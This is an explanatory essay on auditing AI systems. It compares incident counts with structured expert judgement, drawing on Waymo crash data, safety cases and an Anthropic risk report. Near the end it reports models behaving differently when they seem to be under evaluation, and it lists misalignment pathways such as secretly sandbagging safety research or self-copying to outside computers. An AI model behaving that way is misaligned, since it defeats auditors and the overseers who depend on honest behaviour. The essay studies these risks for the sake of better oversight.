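# Outcome-based and judgement-based auditing of AI systems

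## What an audit concludes and on what evidence

In an audit, someone independent of those being examined assesses them against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and employers and airlines use audits to check safety. AI developers are now adopting audits too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026.

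An AI safety auditor can reach a conclusion in two broad ways. In an outcome-based audit, the auditor counts observable events, such as incidents over a year of use, and applies a rule fixed in advance to decide whether the system passes. In a judgement-based audit, an expert weighs different kinds of evidence, such as test results, logs, documents and interviews, and gives a verdict.

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warned that policymakers hear "audit", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" used sometimes as synonyms and sometimes as names for very different work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed clearer definitions. Verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power behind a training run.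 Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Both are forms of assessment, and an audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically to give others assurance. Many researchers use "evaluation" more narrowly, for a test of a model under set conditions. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing kinds of audit because it distinguishes tests from observation of a model in real use.

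Auditors vary in how independent they are of the organisation they audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits by an organisation's own audit team from external audits by outside firms, researchers or official bodies. Internal auditors can help developers improve a system before release, but they rarely publish their results, and outsiders tend not to find them credible.

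### Where the practice comes from

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which Romans used for official examinations of spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern history of auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders had entrusted their money to professional managers and wanted to hold them accountable. Auditors at first compared past transactions with a baseline. From the 1980s they also assessed the processes inside a company that create or contain risk, and advised managers on improving them.

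Safety audits date back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where workers faced a high risk of injury and formed unions to demand better conditions. Food producers and airlines have their own versions. A safety auditor uses checklists, interviews and other tools to check whether a business does in practice what its policies and the law require. According to Mökander, most accidents in engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken components. Safety auditors therefore examine how an organisation works as well as its equipment, and much of the evidence they gather is not numerical.

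### Harm in use, test results and company practices

An auditor of an AI system can look at the harm it has caused in use, its results in tests, or the practices of the company that makes it. Health researchers have long sorted their evidence in a similar way. The systematic review *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* summarises a scheme that Avedis Donabedian proposed in 1966. Structure covers staffing, training and facilities; process covers what staff do to and for the patient; outcome covers the patient's end state, such as illness, death or quality of life. Donabedian expected good structures to promote good processes, and good processes to produce better outcomes. An auditor who examines only company practices relies on good practices leading to better outcomes. Tests of AI models fit the scheme poorly because failing a test harms nobody, and a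 model's behaviour in a test is not a company practice.

Before counting harm in use, an auditor must decide what to count. An incident is an event that caused harm or met a stated definition of unsafe behaviour. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ on whether incidents include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, though they note that the field had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), use the term only for events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.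 They class near misses as "hazards", along with other events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm.

Wei and Heim use "hazard" for an earlier stage, a condition of the system. A situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, and a near miss or a harm event may follow. For example, an AI agent's permission to delete any file on a computer is a hazard. A situation arises when a user runs the agent on a machine full of family photographs. If the agent deletes the photographs, the result is a near miss if a backup restores them and a harm event if there is no backup.

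To interpret a total number of incidents, the auditor also needs the exposure, which is the amount of use in which they occurred, measured in units such as sessions, miles or hours. Fifty incidents in a million sessions is a thousand times the rate of fifty in a billion.

Safety managers call an incident rate a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures conditions thought to come before harm. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives the example of a car assembly line where trips and falls injured 22 workers in a year. The number of falls is the lagging indicator, and how often staff inspect and clear the floor is the leading one. In one version of the example, staff clear the floor every day but people keep falling, because the clearing happens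 in the afternoon and clutter returns by the next morning. The company has fully met its leading target, and only the number of falls shows that the target was badly chosen.

Near misses are hard to assign to either type. OSHA listed the number of near-miss reports as a leading indicator in a proposed update to its safety guidelines, according to Business Insurance (2016), but a near miss is also a past event that an auditor can count. Margaret Seminario, safety director at the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, told the magazine that the label did not really matter and that employers needed to look at both past incidents and present hazards.

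### From evidence to verdict

Auditors can get from the same evidence to a verdict in different ways. Psychologists have studied this step since the 1950s by comparing "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction, in which a formula combines the information, with "clinical" or "holistic" prediction, in which an expert combines it mentally. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that the two differ in how the data are combined, not in where the data came from. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, make the same point about hiring: an interviewer's rating has a subjective element, but an employer can still add it to a test score by a fixed formula. The Apgar score for newborns also combines a clinician's ratings by formula. The clinician gives 0, 1 or 2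 for each of heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and the sum replaces an overall impression of the baby.

| | A fixed rule gives the verdict | An expert weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of events | The auditor compares incidents per million sessions with a limit | A reviewer studies the incident rate, its trend and its causes, then rates the risk |
| Ratings and other qualitative evidence | Assessors score set items from 1 to 5, and the product passes if no item averages below 3 | A reviewer reads logs, interviews staff and rates the risk |

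Two studies that Dawes and colleagues describe provide examples for all four cells. In the first, parole interviewers in Pennsylvania had a count of each prisoner's previous convictions and used their own judgement to rate the risk of future crime. Their ratings had almost no predictive value over the following year, with a correlation of at most 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak. In the second, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall rating bore little relation to how long patients survived, while a formula combining the nine separate ratings did modestly better. The pathologists' separate ratings therefore contained useful information that was lost when they combined them by judgement.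 The researchers in both studies had many similar cases with known outcomes, which an auditor of a handful of AI companies lacks.

A purely outcome-based audit belongs in the top left cell of the table and a purely judgement-based one in the bottom right. Audits can also fall between the two, since an auditor can use a count to inform a judgement or apply a rule to ratings. Even a purely outcome-based audit involves some judgement, because a person has to define an incident and decide whether a borderline event fits the definition. Dawes and colleagues likewise concede that nearly all inputs to statistical models depend on human coding at some stage.

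The phrase "outcome audit" can also mean an examination of a system's outputs, which is closer to the "audit studies" of social science, where researchers vary one detail and record the response. In a well-known case that Mökander recounts, employers received similar fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a guest post on the OECD's website, applies "outcome audit" to the yearly bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, in which an auditor compares success rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The post warns that an employer could illegally adjust scores by group until the rates looked balanced, and an auditor who examined only outputs would not detect it. A test of outputs is an evaluation, even if its results are numerical, whereas an outcome-based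 safety audit relies on a count of incidents in real use and a limit set beforehand.

### One coding agent, two audits

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's computer, and customers use it for 40 million sessions in a year. The figures in this example are invented.

The first auditor counts incidents. Before the year starts, the auditor defines an incident as any session in which the agent deletes or overwrites files outside the folder it was given without being told to. The limit is two incidents per million sessions. At the end of the year, the auditor finds 60 incidents in the logs, a rate of 1.5 per million, so the agent passes.

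That pass means only that during one year, in those sessions, events of one description happened no more than twice per million. A recount could show it wrong. If the auditor had missed 21 incidents, the true total would be 81 and the rate just over the limit. The pass would also be wrong if 12 million of the sessions were automatic start-up checks in which the agent did no work, because the real exposure would then be 28 million sessions and the rate 2.1. A leaked password would not affect the pass, since the definition covers only files. The result also depends heavily on how an incident is defined. If backups restored the files in 45 of the 60 cases before anyone lost work, an auditor using the OECD's terms would report 15 incidents and 45 hazards, and a rate of about 0.4.

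The second auditor is a reviewer who reads 2,000 session logs, including those of all 60 incidents, and interviews a dozen engineers and support staff. The reviewer asks who can widen the agent's permissions and how quickly the company has responded to past failures. The company may also provide a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that the agent is acceptably safe for a given use. The reviewer weighs all this and rates the risk of serious harm over the coming year as "low".

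A reviewer's verdict that a product's risk is "low" covers far more than an outcome-based verdict, because it includes future harms of kinds that have not happened yet, such as leaked passwords. It is also much harder to prove wrong. A disaster the following year would not refute it, since a low risk is not a zero risk, and a year without harm would not confirm it. The verdict could be checked in principle only if the reviewer defined "low" with a number, such as less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of serious harm in a year. Somebody could then follow several hundred products with that rating and count how many caused serious harm within the year.

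Critics can still challenge the reviewer's grounds, but only if they can see the reasoning. They might find that the change records contradict an engineer's account of the permissions, or that another reviewer given the same file rates the risk "high". *Advantages and Limitations of Explicit Criteria*, an article on judging the quality of health care, argues that others can check explicit criteria directly, but that with implicit criteria they depend on the medical reviewer's judgement and integrity unless the reviewer gives detailed reasons.

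The mixed cells of the table can produce different verdicts on the same agent. Suppose the 60 incidents were spread over the four quarters as 10, 13, 15 and 22, with 10 million sessions in each quarter. The agent passes on its rate for the whole year, but a reviewer who sees that the rate rose every quarter, reaching 2.2 per million in the last, might well call the risk moderate. Or suppose three assessors score the company's logging at 3, 3 and 2. The agent fails under a rule that no item may average below 3, even if all three assessors had a good general impression.

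### Model, product and organisation

The subject of an audit can be the model itself, the product built around it with its tools and permissions, or the organisation whose staff decide what to release and how to respond when something goes wrong. The coding agent's incident rate describes the product as customers use it, while tests before release mostly describe the model and interviews mostly describe the organisation. Mökander calls audits of a system's outputs "narrow" and audits of a developer's processes "broad". An outsider can often carry out a narrow audit without the company's cooperation. A broad audit can also uncover why a system misbehaves, such as incomplete training data, but the auditor needs access that companies may be reluctant to give.

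Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the leading developers should examine the whole organisation. They worry that an auditor will examine one component carefully and mistake the result for a finding about the company. A model can do harm without reaching a customer if it is used inside the company or stolen. If the coding agent's makers run a stronger, unreleased version on their own systems, the 40 million customer sessions contain no evidence about it.

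A similar difficulty arises when the system changes over time. If the company replaces the model inside the agent in September but keeps the product's name, the yearly rate of 1.5 averages two different systems, only one of which is still on sale. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly. An auditor of the coding agent might state that the pass holds only until the company changes the model or widens the agent's permissions.

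## The case for counting outcomes

People want safety audits because they want to avoid harm, so supporters of outcome-based audits argue that an auditor should measure harm itself wherever possible. Policies, training and test scores are worth having only if they reduce harm, and an auditor who checks them has to assume that they do. That assumption was false on the assembly line in OSHA's guide, where staff cleared the floor every day but people kept tripping.

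A count is also easier to check than an opinion. A second auditor with the same logs and the same definition of an incident should reach nearly the same total. If the totals differ, the auditors can go through the sessions one by one until they find out why. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture have no comparable way to settle it.

Auditors often depend on the company for fees, access and future work, so a reviewer who gives an overall verdict can favour the company without intending to. Fixing a limit on incidents in advance leaves less room for this bias. An auditor who committed in January to a limit of two incidents per million sessions cannot quietly decide in December that 2.3 is close enough.

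Counts repeated over many years show whether safety is improving, and by how much. Aviation had 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s, according to Bauranov's essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). A series of verdicts such as "adequate" and "good" could not show a hundredfold improvement. The counts need to be expressed as rates, though. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles such cars had driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly from month to month while the number per million miles fell, although both trends were small enough to be due to chance.

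Finally, an auditor who counts harm does not need to tell the company how to prevent it, so the company is free to choose its own methods.

### Regulating by results

Governments have tried this approach, called performance-based regulation, in many industries. As Coglianese explains in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the regulator requires firms to achieve an outcome and leaves them free to choose the means. A conventional rule might require a factory to fit a particular filter to its chimney. A performance-based rule would limit the smoke, and the factory could fit a filter, change its fuel or redesign the process, whichever cost least. The approach is appealing for AI because a rule that named a particular training method could be out of date within a year, while a limit on wrongly deleted files would still make sense.

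*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) drew on a workshop about the experience of several regulatory agencies. The approach works only if regulators can specify the performance they want, measure it and monitor it at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, firms have flexibility but regulators can't tell how they are using it.

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* sets out when a regulator should use each of three approaches. If firms are much alike, the regulator can prescribe one technology for all of them. If firms differ but the regulator can readily measure their results, a performance standard fits better. If firms differ and their results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them, as regulators have done in food safety and industrial safety. AI companies differ from one another and change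 their methods often, which counts against prescribing a technology. The choice between the other two approaches depends on whether an auditor can measure the particular harm. For example, a coding agent's logs record deleted files, but they may contain no trace of a password that the agent leaked and a thief used a year later.

After New Zealand moved to performance-based building rules in the early 1990s, thousands of new homes leaked and rotted. The damage often came to light years after the builders had finished, and this delay made it hard to hold anyone responsible.

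Coglianese has done much to explain performance-based regulation but is cautious about it. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes the reasons for using it as "largely theoretical and conjectural" and notes how little empirical research there is on its strengths and weaknesses. Coglianese recommends that regulators compare it with the alternatives and look closely at enforcement and side effects, not that they avoid it. One of his cautionary cases is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in official tests but not on the road (Coglianese, 2015). The claim that letting firms choose their own methods produces more safety for less money is therefore plausible but weakly supported. There is much stronger evidence for another part of the argument, that a fixed rule has an advantage over an expert's discretion.

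### Formulas against experts

That evidence comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about how best to forecast outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. Meehl argued that an expert who combines several facts into a forecast has to give each of them some weight, even if only by intuition. A formula fitted to past cases derives its weights from the outcomes of those cases and applies them identically every time, while an expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on the same cases, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

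*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The formulas' advantage held across different tasks and levels of expert experience. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on, which is a concern for auditors who rely on talking to staff.

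An average gain of 10% is useful but modest, and experts did about as well as the formula in about half the studies. When the two perform equally well, the formula is still preferable for an audit, because other people can read it and see how it produced the result. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl considered and rejected clinicians' usual objections, and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior.

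These findings support a fixed rule for adding up assessors' ratings as much as they support a limit on incidents per million sessions.

Meehl allowed one famous exception. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because the professor nearly always does. An observer who knows that the professor broke a leg on Thursday should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula, but the effect of one is obvious. Similarly, the coding agent might pass on its rate for the year, and the auditor might then learn that the company had just removed the step in which the agent asks permission before deleting anything. The auditor should not let the pass stand for the coming year.

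Meehl and his collaborators warned that when experts could overrule a formula, they usually did so too often and lost accuracy. Few of the details that strike an expert as exceptional are, like a broken leg, plain facts with a nearly certain effect.

Formulas also need past cases with known outcomes, such as the parole researchers had. An auditor who wanted a formula for catastrophic AI accidents would have no past catastrophes to use, and the available models would be replaced by their makers within months. The limit of two incidents per million in the coding example is a decision about how much harm to tolerate, not a formula of Meehl's kind. Comparing last year's incidents with that limit requires no forecast. Someone makes a forecast only when they treat last year's pass as a reason to trust the product next year.

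### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made the fullest attempt to judge an AI system by counting harm. It publishes a regularly updated comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too.

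| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Chance could not plausibly explain these differences. The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. The exact Poisson method, a standard way to estimate how much a count might vary by chance, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below 3.77. The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. For a count of 3, the same method gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. With a count this small, a few misclassified crashes would matter. Waymo relies on police reports to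 identify serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

The human benchmark took more work than the count of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so they gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so they also raised the human injury rate by nearly half. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The researchers made no such correction for crashes that set off airbags or caused serious injuries.

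The wrong unit could also have skewed the comparison. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

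Waymo also sorts crashes into 11 types, and its gains vary by type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the human benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The gain was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, which does not require mileage. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, its share must fall too. On Waymo's figures, intersection crashes account for about 39% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 8% of Waymo's. The method works for companies that keep their mileage secret, but it cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that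 its results are consistent with Waymo's.

#### An outside count

All the figures in the table come from the company under examination. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own count in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They took every report that operators of driverless and supervised self-driving cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then read the written accounts and excluded about a quarter of the incidents, which had happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the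 other cases. They judged that 159 incidents would or might have been reported.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The mileage data still came from Waymo, because no other company published enough and no federal rule required it.

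Teoh and colleagues' study independently supports the main result, and it also shows how much judgement can go into a count. The researchers set aside 78% of the 736 crashes based on short, often partly redacted descriptions. They had some evidence that their sorting was sensible, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the cases they marked "yes" and 16% of those they marked "no". They still called the method unsustainable because the number of reports keeps growing.

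The choice of benchmark also matters. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Some of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crashes, because the figures from Teoh and colleagues show a reduction of about 76% for injury crashes alone. The human injury crash rates also differ. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. The lower rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's benchmark reflects the busier streets where its cars drive. Waymo does much better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but if its lead had been small, the choice of benchmark could have changed the conclusion.

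Counting outcomes has also produced unfavourable results for a company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco for Waymo, Cruise and human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it, although Waymo had only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. An auditor relying on the two companies' statements about safety might have struggled to tell them apart. But the analysis came too late to be a warning, because Cruise had already stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

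#### Objections to the comparison

Several critics think that beating the average driver proves too little. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues point out that it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven models. The reply is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it doesn't show whether the cars are as safe as they could be.

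Others object that the cars have an easy job, and analysts in Quartz (2026) noted that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Excluding freeways and using local crash rates corrects for much of this. Waymo's cities also get little snow, so neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones include much driving in it. Waymo has not been able to adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are yearly averages. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, since Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Without mileage by hour, however, we can't tell what that difference implies about risk.

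Robotaxis also drive without passengers, and crashes on those trips can't injure anyone inside the robotaxi. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. The lower injury rate is therefore due partly to empty cars and partly to better driving. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

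Bauranov argues that a low overall rate can hide failures peculiar to machines. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year, but a violation that injures no one doesn't add to the injury count. Robotaxis from more than one company have also kept moving after hitting someone or something. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes but leaves out near misses and sensor failures. Bauranov wants companies to report those too, and every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour once any operator's cars have shown it.

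A supporter of counting can accept all of this and count more kinds of event. School-bus violations are easy to define, and an auditor could set a limit for them, but someone must first notice a few and recognise them as a new type of failure.

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, using tests and a safety case, and uses the crash comparison only as a later check. The crash rates combine many versions of the software because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to compare on their own. An outcome-based audit would also require a limit set before the cars began driving, and no one set one. An auditor could easily add a limit, for example that the rate of injury crashes must stay below half the local human rate, and on present figures Waymo would pass in all five cities.

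### Sampling models in real use

Robotaxi operators have to report their crashes, which happen in public. No comparable record exists for chatbots and AI agents, whose failures may be visible only in private logs. Auditors can test the models instead, but a model may behave differently during a test. In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) put this problem to two researchers, who drew different lessons from it.

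In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported giving leading models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

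Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and also need a way to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. This is an argument for observing real use, though Chiodo does not advocate relying on numbers alone and says that auditors mainly need access to people. Steinhardt was unconvinced by the idea of having people evaluate a random sample of interactions: "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

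Chiodo and Steinhardt worry about different failures. Chiodo worries that a test may give the wrong rate for a known kind of misbehaviour. A random sample of real sessions would correct that rate if the misbehaviour were common enough to turn up, but reviewers who drew 2,000 of the coding agent's 40 million sessions at random would almost certainly miss all 60 incidents. Steinhardt worries about misbehaviour that has not happened yet, which no sample of past sessions can contain. For example, a developer about to give an agent access to customers' bank accounts for the first time has no sessions with that access to sample.

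## The case for structured expert judgement

The developer in that example still has to decide, before the first session, whether to give its agent access to the bank accounts. Supporters of judgement-based audits think the most important decisions about AI safety are like this one. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the count of catastrophes is zero for both safe and dangerous models. By the time the counts differed, a catastrophe would already have happened.

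Developers also replace their models before a long record can build up. On 9 June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. By 1 September, METR (2026) was reporting on Mythos 5.1. An auditor who set out to collect a full year of incident data on either model might well finish after most customers have moved to a newer one.

Tests can partly make up for a missing record, but the best models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities without harder ones. Its staff therefore also considered the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. They judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer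 would require more time, tests and information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Auditors also learn little from counts about why accidents happen. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised how the operator ran its maintenance permits and shift handovers. He also found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety. An auditor could not have located the weakness in permits and handovers from the platform's accident rate, but could have discovered it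 by following a few permits through a change of shift and asking the night crew what they knew.

Meehl and his successors showed that expert judgement has a poor record against formulas, so its supporters propose structured judgement, in which experts answer set questions, use rating scales, record their reasons and submit to review, rather than just giving an overall impression. The pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's disease are one reason to make experts assess the parts of a problem first. Whether structure makes experts agree or makes them right is a separate question.

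### How a safety case works

The best-known kind of structured judgement about hazardous technology is the safety case, which Britain developed in its nuclear industry. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament required commercial nuclear operators to hold a licence, and licensees came to justify the safety of their plants in writing.

Offshore operators had mostly followed detailed rules, and inspectors checked whether they complied. In his 1990 report on Piper Alpha, Cullen recommended that each operator identify the major hazards of its own platform and show that it had them under control. Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. An operator had to send its safety case to the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and could not run the platform until the safety case was accepted. Cullen thought the exercise would first of all make companies satisfy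 themselves that their operations were safe. Coglianese and Lazer would call this approach management-based regulation.

To illustrate the steps with another invented example, suppose the makers of the coding agent want to let it pay small businesses' invoices. They start with a claim specific enough to be proved false: during the next six months, no customer will lose more than $5,000 through payments the customer did not authorise.

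They then divide the claim into three sub-claims that would together make it true: the agent can pay at most $500 at a time, it can make at most ten payments an hour, and staff will freeze it within an hour of the first unauthorised payment. If all three hold, the largest possible loss is $5,000.

Each sub-claim needs evidence. For the payment limits, the makers can provide the relevant code and a record of their engineers' attempts to get round the limits. For the freeze, they can provide records of how long staff took to react in a series of drills in which someone planted an unauthorised payment.

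Finally, the makers list the doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the agent might open a second session with its own allowance of ten payments, or all the drills might have taken place on weekday afternoons. The makers have to answer each doubt with further evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the doubt open for the reader to see. If a drill on a Sunday night takes three hours, they can claim only that losses will stay below $15,000.

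Writing this case required no record of past thefts. Because a critic can dispute any part of it, it is much easier to challenge than a reviewer's unexplained rating of "low".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that AI developers could make for safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, a developer might also defer to the advice of AI systems that have proved credible. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens as models improve.

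### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to its own models. A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. This one describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when Anthropic's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. One section covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation might misuse that access in ways that make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways by which this could happen, such as a model secretly holding back effort on safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

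Under Anthropic's definition, misalignment can be present inside a model's computation even when its output looks harmless. An auditor could not count something like that directly, so Anthropic has to infer how much there is. It distinguishes misalignment that it already has reason to expect ("known") from two unknown types. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss. For each of the three, the risk is a product:

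risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic supports its estimate with eight claims.

| | What Anthropic assessed | Its assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
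| 3 | Whether unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Whether safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Whether safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Whether the list of threats is good enough | Sufficient |
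| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

These claims use words where the formula requires numbers, and readers may interpret the words very differently. For example, two readers could both agree with Anthropic on claims 3 and 6 but reach different estimates. One might take "very unlikely" as 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm. Multiplying 2% by the remaining 30% gives 0.6% of the worst-case harm. The other might choose 10% and 60%, which gives 4%, nearly seven times as much.

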